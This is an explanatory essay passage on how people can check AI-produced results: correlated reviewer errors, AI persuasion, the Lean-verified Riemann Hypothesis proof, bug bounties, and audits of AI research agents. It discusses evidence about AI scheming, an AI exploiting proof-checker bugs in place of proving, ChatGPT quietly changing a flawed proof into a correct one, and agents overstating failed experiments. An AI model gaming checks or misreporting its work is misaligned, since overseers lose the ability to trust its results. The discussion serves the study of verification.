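An AI reviewer is most useful when it finds something. Another comment in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay described asking a language model whether a paper was missing an important idea. The reader can usually check whether the model is right if it names one, but has no way to verify that nothing is missing if it replies that the paper looks good.

More checkers would help if they missed different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of mistakes will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if the second is a copy of the first and repeats its oversights. If 5% of mistakes escape every available AI, perhaps because the systems all learned from the same textbooks, then any number of AI checkers will still miss at least 5%, and a producer that keeps whatever passes will tend to accumulate the mistakes that none of them can detect.

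Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI systems to make the same mistakes. Many run on the same weights, their developers train them on much of the same data, and systems trained against the same model of human approval inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, as do researchers who use the same methods. It is plausible that AI systems have more in common with each other than people do, but Bowkis and colleagues argue for this without measuring it.

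Shared mistakes can also mislead someone who combines many sound-looking results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI is not scheming, but all rely on one theory of how such systems behave. To put numbers on the example, suppose that the AI initially has a 50% chance of being a schemer. Each paper would certainly get a favourable result if the AI were not scheming, and would get one half the time if it were. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 1,000. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten results would be favourable whether or not the AI was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 1 in 6. A reviewer who read the papers one at a time could still approve all ten, because none of them needs to contain a mistake of its own.

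### When people stop listening

People usually treat being convinced by an argument as some evidence that its conclusion is true. Suppose human advocates can convince an expert of 60% of the true claims they argue for and 20% of the false ones. If she starts at even odds and is convinced, she can raise her probability that the claim is true to 75%. Now suppose an AI can convince her of 95% of claims, whether true or false. Being convinced is then no longer evidence, and her probability stays at 50%. If she doesn't know whether the AI would argue as readily for a false claim, it is reasonable for her to ignore its arguments, but she then also misses the true claims she would once have learned from argument.

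Beth Barnes described how such an AI might come about in *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3. Developers can train a system to persuade by having it talk to people and then asking them what they think. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Training a system to explain things correctly is harder, because the listener's opinion doesn't show whether the explanation was right. She feared that people who expected manipulation would let themselves and their children hear only what fitted their existing beliefs, and that society might in the extreme split into isolated groups.

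She also had doubts. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, and she noted that only about 5% of Americans switched which of the two main parties they leaned toward between 2011 and 2017. She gave a 15% probability to highly persuasive AI arriving at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called her numbers very made up. Her evidence is old and mostly concerns political campaigns by people, who can't spend months talking to each voter.

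Some readers already don't want to read AI-written arguments, for a milder reason. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), doesn't want to receive AI-written emails about philosophy and thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. He argues that when a human expert writes something, that is evidence the view deserves thought. He can't read everything, and AI has made it easy to produce text that looks worth reading. His rule saves attention, but it also excludes correct arguments written by AI.

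One reply is that people could use checks that don't depend on being persuaded. Someone who distrusts every argument can still try the combination on a bicycle lock, run a program or wait for a predicted eclipse. A minister could announce before a briefing that only the results of a pilot scheme will change her mind. Superhuman persuasion would do little damage for claims that have such a check.

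The reply is weaker for anyone who relies on somebody else to check. Most patients will never see the data from a drug trial, so they must still decide whether to believe the person who reports it. A track record doesn't fully solve the problem. Barnes imagined an assistant that gives excellent advice on everyday matters, where its user can see whether it is right, and so earns the user's trust on matters where the user can't. Another AI might filter out manipulation, but the user would have to trust that one too, and it would have trouble deciding what to remove. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. And people may have only argument to go on when they judge a philosophical thesis or a fifty-year forecast.

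### Where the two cases disagree

Most of the disagreement between the optimists and the pessimists comes down to five questions of fact.

- For which kinds of claim does a cheap check on the result exist, and how much of what people want to know does it settle?
- Does training reward AI systems for being right or for seeming right, and does it make their mistakes harder to catch?
- Does a second AI help a weaker evaluator to reach the right verdict, or does it miss the same mistakes and defend them?
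- Do polish and stated reasons still help a reader to tell right answers from wrong ones?
- Can outsiders audit an AI's decisions at least as well as they can question a person who has made the same ones?

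## Mathematics: a proof no one can read, checked by machine

The clearest case of an AI's result that can be checked with little effort comes from pure mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (every point where it equals 0) is either a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on) or a complex number with real part 1/2. These zeros determine the spacing of the prime numbers.

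Alpöge posted a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant, but no readable proof. Reading the code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered Claude's share of the argument. He had relied on an AI's summary to describe it, and he warned that his description "might make zero sense".

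A novice using the signs Goldman listed would have had good reason to doubt Alpöge. He could not fully explain his own argument, and his statement named no outside expert who had reviewed it. He also worked for a company that was listing its shares on the stock market that week, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out. Yet a day later Lean's maintainers declared "full confidence" in the proof.

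### How Lean checks a proof

Microsoft began developing Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathematicians adopted it because it lets them write a claim and the argument for it so precisely that a program can check every step.

Slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, use the example of proving that the square of an odd number is odd. The user first defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, then states the theorem. To prove it, the user has to show that n × n also equals twice some whole number plus 1. That whole number is 2k² + 2k, because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. If the user gives 2k² instead, the two sides of the equation don't match and Lean rejects the proof.

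Most of Lean is software that helps people write proofs. Bugs there do little harm because a small program called the kernel still checks each step of the resulting proof against the rules of logic. This check doesn't depend on why the author chose a step, just as a child can check a sudoku without knowing how anyone solved it.

The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Suppose the user mistakenly defines "odd" as n = 2k. Lean will still accept a proof that the square of an "odd" number is "odd", because the square of an even number is even. Lean's manual therefore distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

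### The four checks

On his Xena Project blog on 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four criteria for accepting a proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The statement must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, reports that Alpöge's proof met all four.

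Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge did not have to write one. It says that if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics, whereas a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A number theorist can read all this in a minute, though the statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of zeta. The joint statement says experts in both Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it.

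Dozens of people then compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. To make sure it proved the right theorem, the community wrote a separate file containing only the theorem's statement and used two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge had proved. Finally, several checkers examined the raw proof in an export that contained no runnable code, so that nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with them.

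The fullest record of the first day is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a web page by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It covers the hypothesis and four related theorems that Alpöge proved in the same code. The times of day are for 20 November, in UTC.

| Check | Tool | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
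| The code compiles | Lean | All 175,187 files, no errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| No extra assumptions | Lean's list of axioms | Three standard axioms only | Not given |
| Nobody has altered the library | Comparison with the official copy | 8,322 Mathlib files identical, byte for byte | Not given |
| The theorems are the right ones | con-leche, in comparison mode | All five match | Finished at 21:19 |
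| The proof is valid | leanchecker, which uses Lean's kernel | Accepted every file | Finished at about 18:17 |
| The proof is valid | nanoda, a kernel written separately in the language Rust | Accepted the full export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| The proof is valid | con-leche | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| The proof is valid | lean4lean | Accepted every file | Finished at about 21:55 |

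Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. When Sutherland last updated the page, Lean's own kernel and Comparator, the other tool for matching statements, were still processing the export. The joint statement lists both among the checks that had succeeded by the next day.

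Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that had found the proof. The verdicts came from ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, so this connection matters much less than it would if he had asked Claude for its opinion. People elsewhere ran the programs too. Sutherland posted the files with instructions, so anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check.

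Evaluators could work this quickly because other people had already done much of the work. They had spent years building Mathlib, and they had agreed on a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to check proofs against before anyone had a proof to defend.

### What could still be wrong

A file can contain a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have solved a famous problem, warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it means something else. Lean also lets users redefine basic operations, so a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem may mean something different. Alpöge's proof used Mathlib's own statement, and Sutherland's comparison showed that the library files it depended on were the official ones.

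Most theorems have no such statement ready in advance. In Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users, Timothy Chow argued that a proof of a well-known conjecture is much easier to certify than a lemma from somebody's preprint, because an average referee would find it very hard to tell whether the Lean version of the lemma matched the written one. Even short statements can contain errors. *announcing frontiermath erdos*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test for AI systems made of 68 open problems in Lean. AI had translated 18 of the statements, and Epoch AI warned that errors might remain.

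A proof can also depend on an assumption that its readers haven't noticed. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a careless or dishonest author could add the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unfinished steps. In April 2025 a Lean user noticed that some proofs published with the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that could let a failed search for the next step insert the placeholder without a warning.

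Lean's command for listing axioms would have exposed that mistake. For Alpöge's theorems it listed only three, all standard in Lean, including a form of the axiom of choice that most mathematicians accept. But in 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote code that produced a proof of a contradiction without any suspicious axiom appearing in the list. Checking the exported proof with separate programs protects against that kind of trick.

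The most troubling possibility is a bug in the kernel, because a kernel that accepts one false step can be made to accept any statement. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for years people had found very few serious bugs of this type. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, in the other checkers and in other proof assistants. Some people began to wonder whether an AI asked for a hard proof might look for a bug instead.

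The earlier argument about mistakes that survive review also applies to a machine reviewer, since repeated attempts may find a bug before they find a proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to, and he calls the concern theoretical. The DeepSeek proofs show that a system can benefit from a bug whether or not it has anything like an intention to cheat.

One defence against bugs in a proof checker is to use several checkers written by different people in different languages. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. Those bugs would also have to let through the same false step, which is even less likely. But all the checkers implement Lean's logic, so an inconsistency in that logic could affect every one of them.

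Breitner's answer was a verified checker, one that comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. He made a first attempt with Claude's help in the summer of 2026 but abandoned it because it was too slow. He had only just created its successor, con-leche, when Alpöge made his announcement. The guarantee for con-leche is relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so it also addresses the worry about Lean's logic. People still have to trust set theory, the proof that con-leche is correct, and the computers that run it. Nobody has measured the remaining false acceptance rate, but it is hard to think of a long refereed proof that has passed such a strict check.

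### A paper and its code can disagree

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that one of its models had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. The company released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they did not match.

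One of their examples is a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main theorem. It concerns an equation whose solution depends on an input function. The paper claims a limit on the size of the solution and its first m derivatives in terms of the input and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean version needs m + 5 derivatives of the input. The extra derivative can only loosen the limit, so the Lean statement is easier to prove, and proving it doesn't by itself prove the written one.

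The looser limit was still enough for the rest of the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The main theorem is therefore safe to use, but a mathematician who used the paper's lemma elsewhere would be relying on a claim that this code does not prove.

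Bastounis and colleagues also show how such a mismatch can hide a mistake. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked a version of ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product is negative when x is 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

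They also prove that faithfully translating arbitrary mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do that in every case, so no translator can work for every mathematical text. A group of experts can still agree on one short statement, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis. Readers can rely on Lean to check the proof, but someone still has to read the statement.

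### When there is no formal proof

Human referees have struggled with long proofs too. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. People wrote the argument, but it relied on large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees were almost sure the proof was right but could not certify all of it. Hales still wanted to convince the world, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, so he led a team that rewrote the whole proof for proof assistants and finished in 2014.

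Writing the formal proof took the most work in that project. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) reports that people used to allow about forty hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, as Cook guesses, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Those hours were spent on a large number of computers, so they are not equivalent to 17 hours of one person's work, but the time saved is still enormous. This suggests that AI can make a mathematical claim easier to check by supplying a formal proof with it.

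AI does not always supply a formal proof. In August, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model formalised each argument in Lean. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts. Only about 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that the results without formal proofs might contain errors.

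One such error appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one mistake had spread through several papers, and thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

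Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that isn't a reliable error rate, because most of the manuscripts have had little scrutiny. Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that Lean had not checked. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without knowing how the model behaved on those problems, readers have little idea how often it produces a convincing argument that is wrong.

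Reviewers also had to decide which results deserved their time. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof. If all thirty had had formal proofs, a proof assistant could have checked them overnight, but Buzzard would still have had to judge which ones were worth reading.

Outsiders cannot start checking some claims because the evidence is withheld. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Until the proof is public, other mathematicians can rely only on the word of the company and the committee.

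A proof written by a human is not necessarily easier to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge, in a draft of more than 900 pages written without AI. The draft was unfinished, and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that it has gaps in its logic. So far, mathematicians can accept Alpöge's proof despite hardly being able to read it, but they cannot accept Masullo's readable draft.

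### A proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee that the theorem is true. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) notes that a proof also gives an understanding of why it is true. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the truth was arguably the least interesting part, since most mathematicians had assumed it for decades. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March 2026 that people valued such problems partly because solving them would require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between old ones. If nobody can extract the new ideas from 17 million lines of code, the proof lacks much of what mathematicians wanted from it.

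James Maynard, a number theorist at the University of Oxford, has made this complaint about both famous AI proofs. He told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the Navier–Stokes paper. When Alpöge's proof appeared, he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng went further. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compared the proof to a helicopter flying to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but have nothing to do with mountaineering.

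The objection is strong as an account of what mathematicians value, but much weaker as a reason to doubt the result. Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who said he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer was "way pickier" than he was. If it accepted the proof, he very probably would too once he had done the work. A referee who follows a proof learns both that it is right and why it works, whereas Lean shows only that it is right.

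Mathematicians can use a theorem they know is true without understanding its proof. Large parts of number theory consist of results that assume the Riemann Hypothesis or a more general version of it, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption from many of them. Alpöge's code covers the general version only for Dirichlet L-functions, so results that assume it for a wider class of functions are still conditional.

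A formal proof can also be a starting point for understanding. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had lingering doubts about an important proof of his own and asked others to check it. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team under Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections and simplified it without fully understanding it. Lean checked whether the proof still worked after each change, so the team could experiment safely. Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating "the thick jungle that this proof is".

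People have begun to do the same with Alpöge's code. Datta reports that an unnamed group has cut it to about 76,000 lines. If that is right, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft that explains the methods, and Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Some of the outline is already known. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

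It is too early to say how much new mathematics the proof contains. When experts analysed an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found that it combined many familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that Alpöge's proof looked completely different at first glance.

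The case also shows that a proof can be transparent without being legible. Every step of Alpöge's proof is public, so it is as transparent as a proof can be, but hardly anyone can follow the reasoning. Evaluators accepted it because they could verify it without relying on Alpöge's explanation or trusting Claude. Hardwig's chain of appeals to experts ends here with a file that dozens of people have checked without reading.

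The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has a different standard. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Its president, Martin Bridson, has since told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided what to do. As of December 2026 no journal had published a complete, readable account of the proof, so the two-year wait had not begun.

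## Discoveries that only an experiment or a test can confirm

Alpöge's proof was quick to check because a program could do it. No proof assistant can establish that a chemist has made a new compound or that an enzyme edits genes. Somebody has to run a test, which may take a few minutes of a programmer's time or many months in a laboratory. AI has made all these kinds of claims easier to produce, so the time and effort needed to test them matter more than they used to.

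### Reports of software flaws

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of devices. Until the end of January 2026, the project paid bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting genuine security flaws. It stopped because people were using AI to submit many plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

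A false report takes much less time to write than to check. If a report takes a minute to write with AI and has a one in a thousand chance of earning $5,000, the sender can expect to earn $5 on average for that minute. A maintainer (one of the people who look after the program) may need three hours to establish that the reported flaw isn't real.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, tried several remedies before he ended the bounty. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he first required people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. Stenberg blames people more than AI, and expects them to keep sending such reports as long as marketing promises it works.

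An effective ban on AI-assisted reports would have blocked many real discoveries. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that quotes the Swedish news site etn.se, reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Nobody could determine what share of the AI reports were nonsense, so curl's experience doesn't show whether they were wrong more often than human ones. But after a hundred valid reports, the use of AI is a poor reason to reject a report.

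A project can instead ask for a demonstration that the maintainer can repeat. The maintainer then runs a short script on an unmodified copy of the program to see whether the program misbehaves, rather than reading the code to work out whether the conditions in the report could ever arise. Good writing no longer helps the sender of a false report, because a script for an imaginary flaw does nothing. If 20 reports arrive, only one is genuine, and each takes three hours to investigate, the maintainer spends 60 hours to find one flaw. If each report comes with a script that takes ten minutes to run, and only the genuine one works, the maintainer spends 200 minutes on the scripts and three hours on the real flaw, or a little over six hours in all.

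The maintainer still has to judge whether a crash matters, because a script may crash the program in a way that no attacker could exploit, or only under settings that nobody uses. Requiring a demonstration also raises the false rejection rate, because some real flaws are hard to trigger on demand.

Maintainers can also use AI to look for flaws themselves. Stenberg wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as part of Project Glasswing. Someone still has to confirm what the model finds, but a maintainer who runs the search gains no reward by inventing flaws.

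### Research reports with a source for every statement

A research report is harder to check than a single flaw because it makes dozens of claims of different kinds. Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper, much as Finnveden hoped AI systems would.

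Edison Scientific had scientists audit 102 statements from three Kosmos reports (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). The statements were sorted by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation of the two together. The scientists judged each one by doing their own analysis or literature search. They did not see Kosmos's code or citations, so they were less likely to repeat its mistakes. The paper gives the results as percentages, and the counts below are the whole numbers that fit them.

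| Origin of the statement | Checked | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretive statements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, one would expect the most trouble with interpretation, since neither rerunning the analysis nor checking a citation can settle it. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The evaluators also found that it made claims that were too strong.

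One of the runs shows how a good analysis can lead to a conclusion that the data don't support. Kosmos examined chemical measurements from the brains of mice that had cooled down. Its estimates for the 15 leading chemicals almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. Like them, it concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out that the cells were also making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues concede that the data couldn't settle this, because the measurements showed how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the cells were making it.

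Repeating the analysis would not have exposed that problem. The team had an AI agent test a different finding five times on the same data, and all five runs supported it. Such repetition can catch a coding error, but it can't show that a dataset is unusual or lacks a key measurement. For a finding about ageing brain cells, the team used a harder test and looked for the same pattern in another research group's data. They found it, though the changes were more modest.

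A typical Kosmos report presents three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims. At the accuracy the audit found, roughly 15 to 20 claims per report would be wrong, and the reader wouldn't know which. If a conclusion depends on five statements that each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 33%. The citations make each statement easier to check, but Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, so experts have to do it, which takes a long time.

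The audit is limited because Edison Scientific was assessing its own product and did not put any human-written reports through the same procedure. Human scientists also overinterpret their data, so we can't tell from the 57.9% whether Kosmos does it more.

### Asking the people who know the question best

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an AI agent worked on the main question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for. The papers' own authors, who had already spent months on these questions, then graded the AI's work as they would a conference submission.

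The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, a $3,000 model budget, separate computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The human authors' answers were not yet online. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in to fix a bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result.

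The authors rejected both papers anyway, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested ambitious ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples, dropped them when they failed, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. An evaluator who only reran the code would have confirmed the numbers and missed these problems.

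The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

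Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell from this whether AI can recognise bad research even when it can't do good research, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To measure the false rejection rate, they would have to give the AI reviewer some good papers too.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But there were similar problems when a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was run on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so their results are better evidence about how to check AI research than about what the latest systems can do.

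Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker check. NeurIPS has twice sent a set of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that were accepted. Grading by the original authors avoids these problems, but they need days to grade each paper, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers.

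### Making the material

Computers can check part of a prediction about a new material, but confirming it requires making the material. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which should be stable. At the same time, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

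GNoME's crystals counted as stable if a calculation predicted that they wouldn't tend to break down into other compounds. Running this calculation costs far less than making a crystal, but it doesn't show that anyone can make the crystal or would find it useful. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

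An experiment reduces false acceptances only if somebody interprets the result correctly. A-Lab had done the expensive part of the check by making real powders. It then used software to identify them by comparing each powder's X-ray pattern with the pattern expected for the target. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reviewed the products and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. They also thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions had given each element its own positions.

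Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed binders, small proteins meant to stick to a chosen target. Designing one used to take experts months. Outside evaluators tested the designs for 15 targets, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded on 14. The laboratory work still took weeks, so testing now takes up a larger share of the total time. A binder that sticks to its target would still need much more work to become a drug.

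The same announcement covered reading instrument data, which had been A-Lab's weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude analysed a file from a chemical instrument in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. Anthropic said that the model first checked its reading of the file against the instrument's own totals. That check was sensible, but the company was reporting on its own models, and the findings had not yet been peer reviewed by outsiders. They also provide little evidence about whether AI can now identify a new crystal from its X-ray pattern.

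### Who discovered the enzyme?

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), Anthropic made the more ambitious claim that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look.

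One agent found a repeating stretch of DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had told Claude about the enzymes while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

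People can ask whether the claim is true, whether it is new, and whether the AI found it. Each question needs different evidence.

Anyone with access to the database can check whether the repeats are in the DNA. Mestre's complaint makes their existence more credible, since he says he found them too. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the repeats are highly active while a virus that carries them infects bacteria. What the system does is much harder to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects that it could be a new way of editing genes. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Only laboratory experiments can show whether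 Amodei is right, and Anthropic's scientists had done only the first of them at the time of the announcement.

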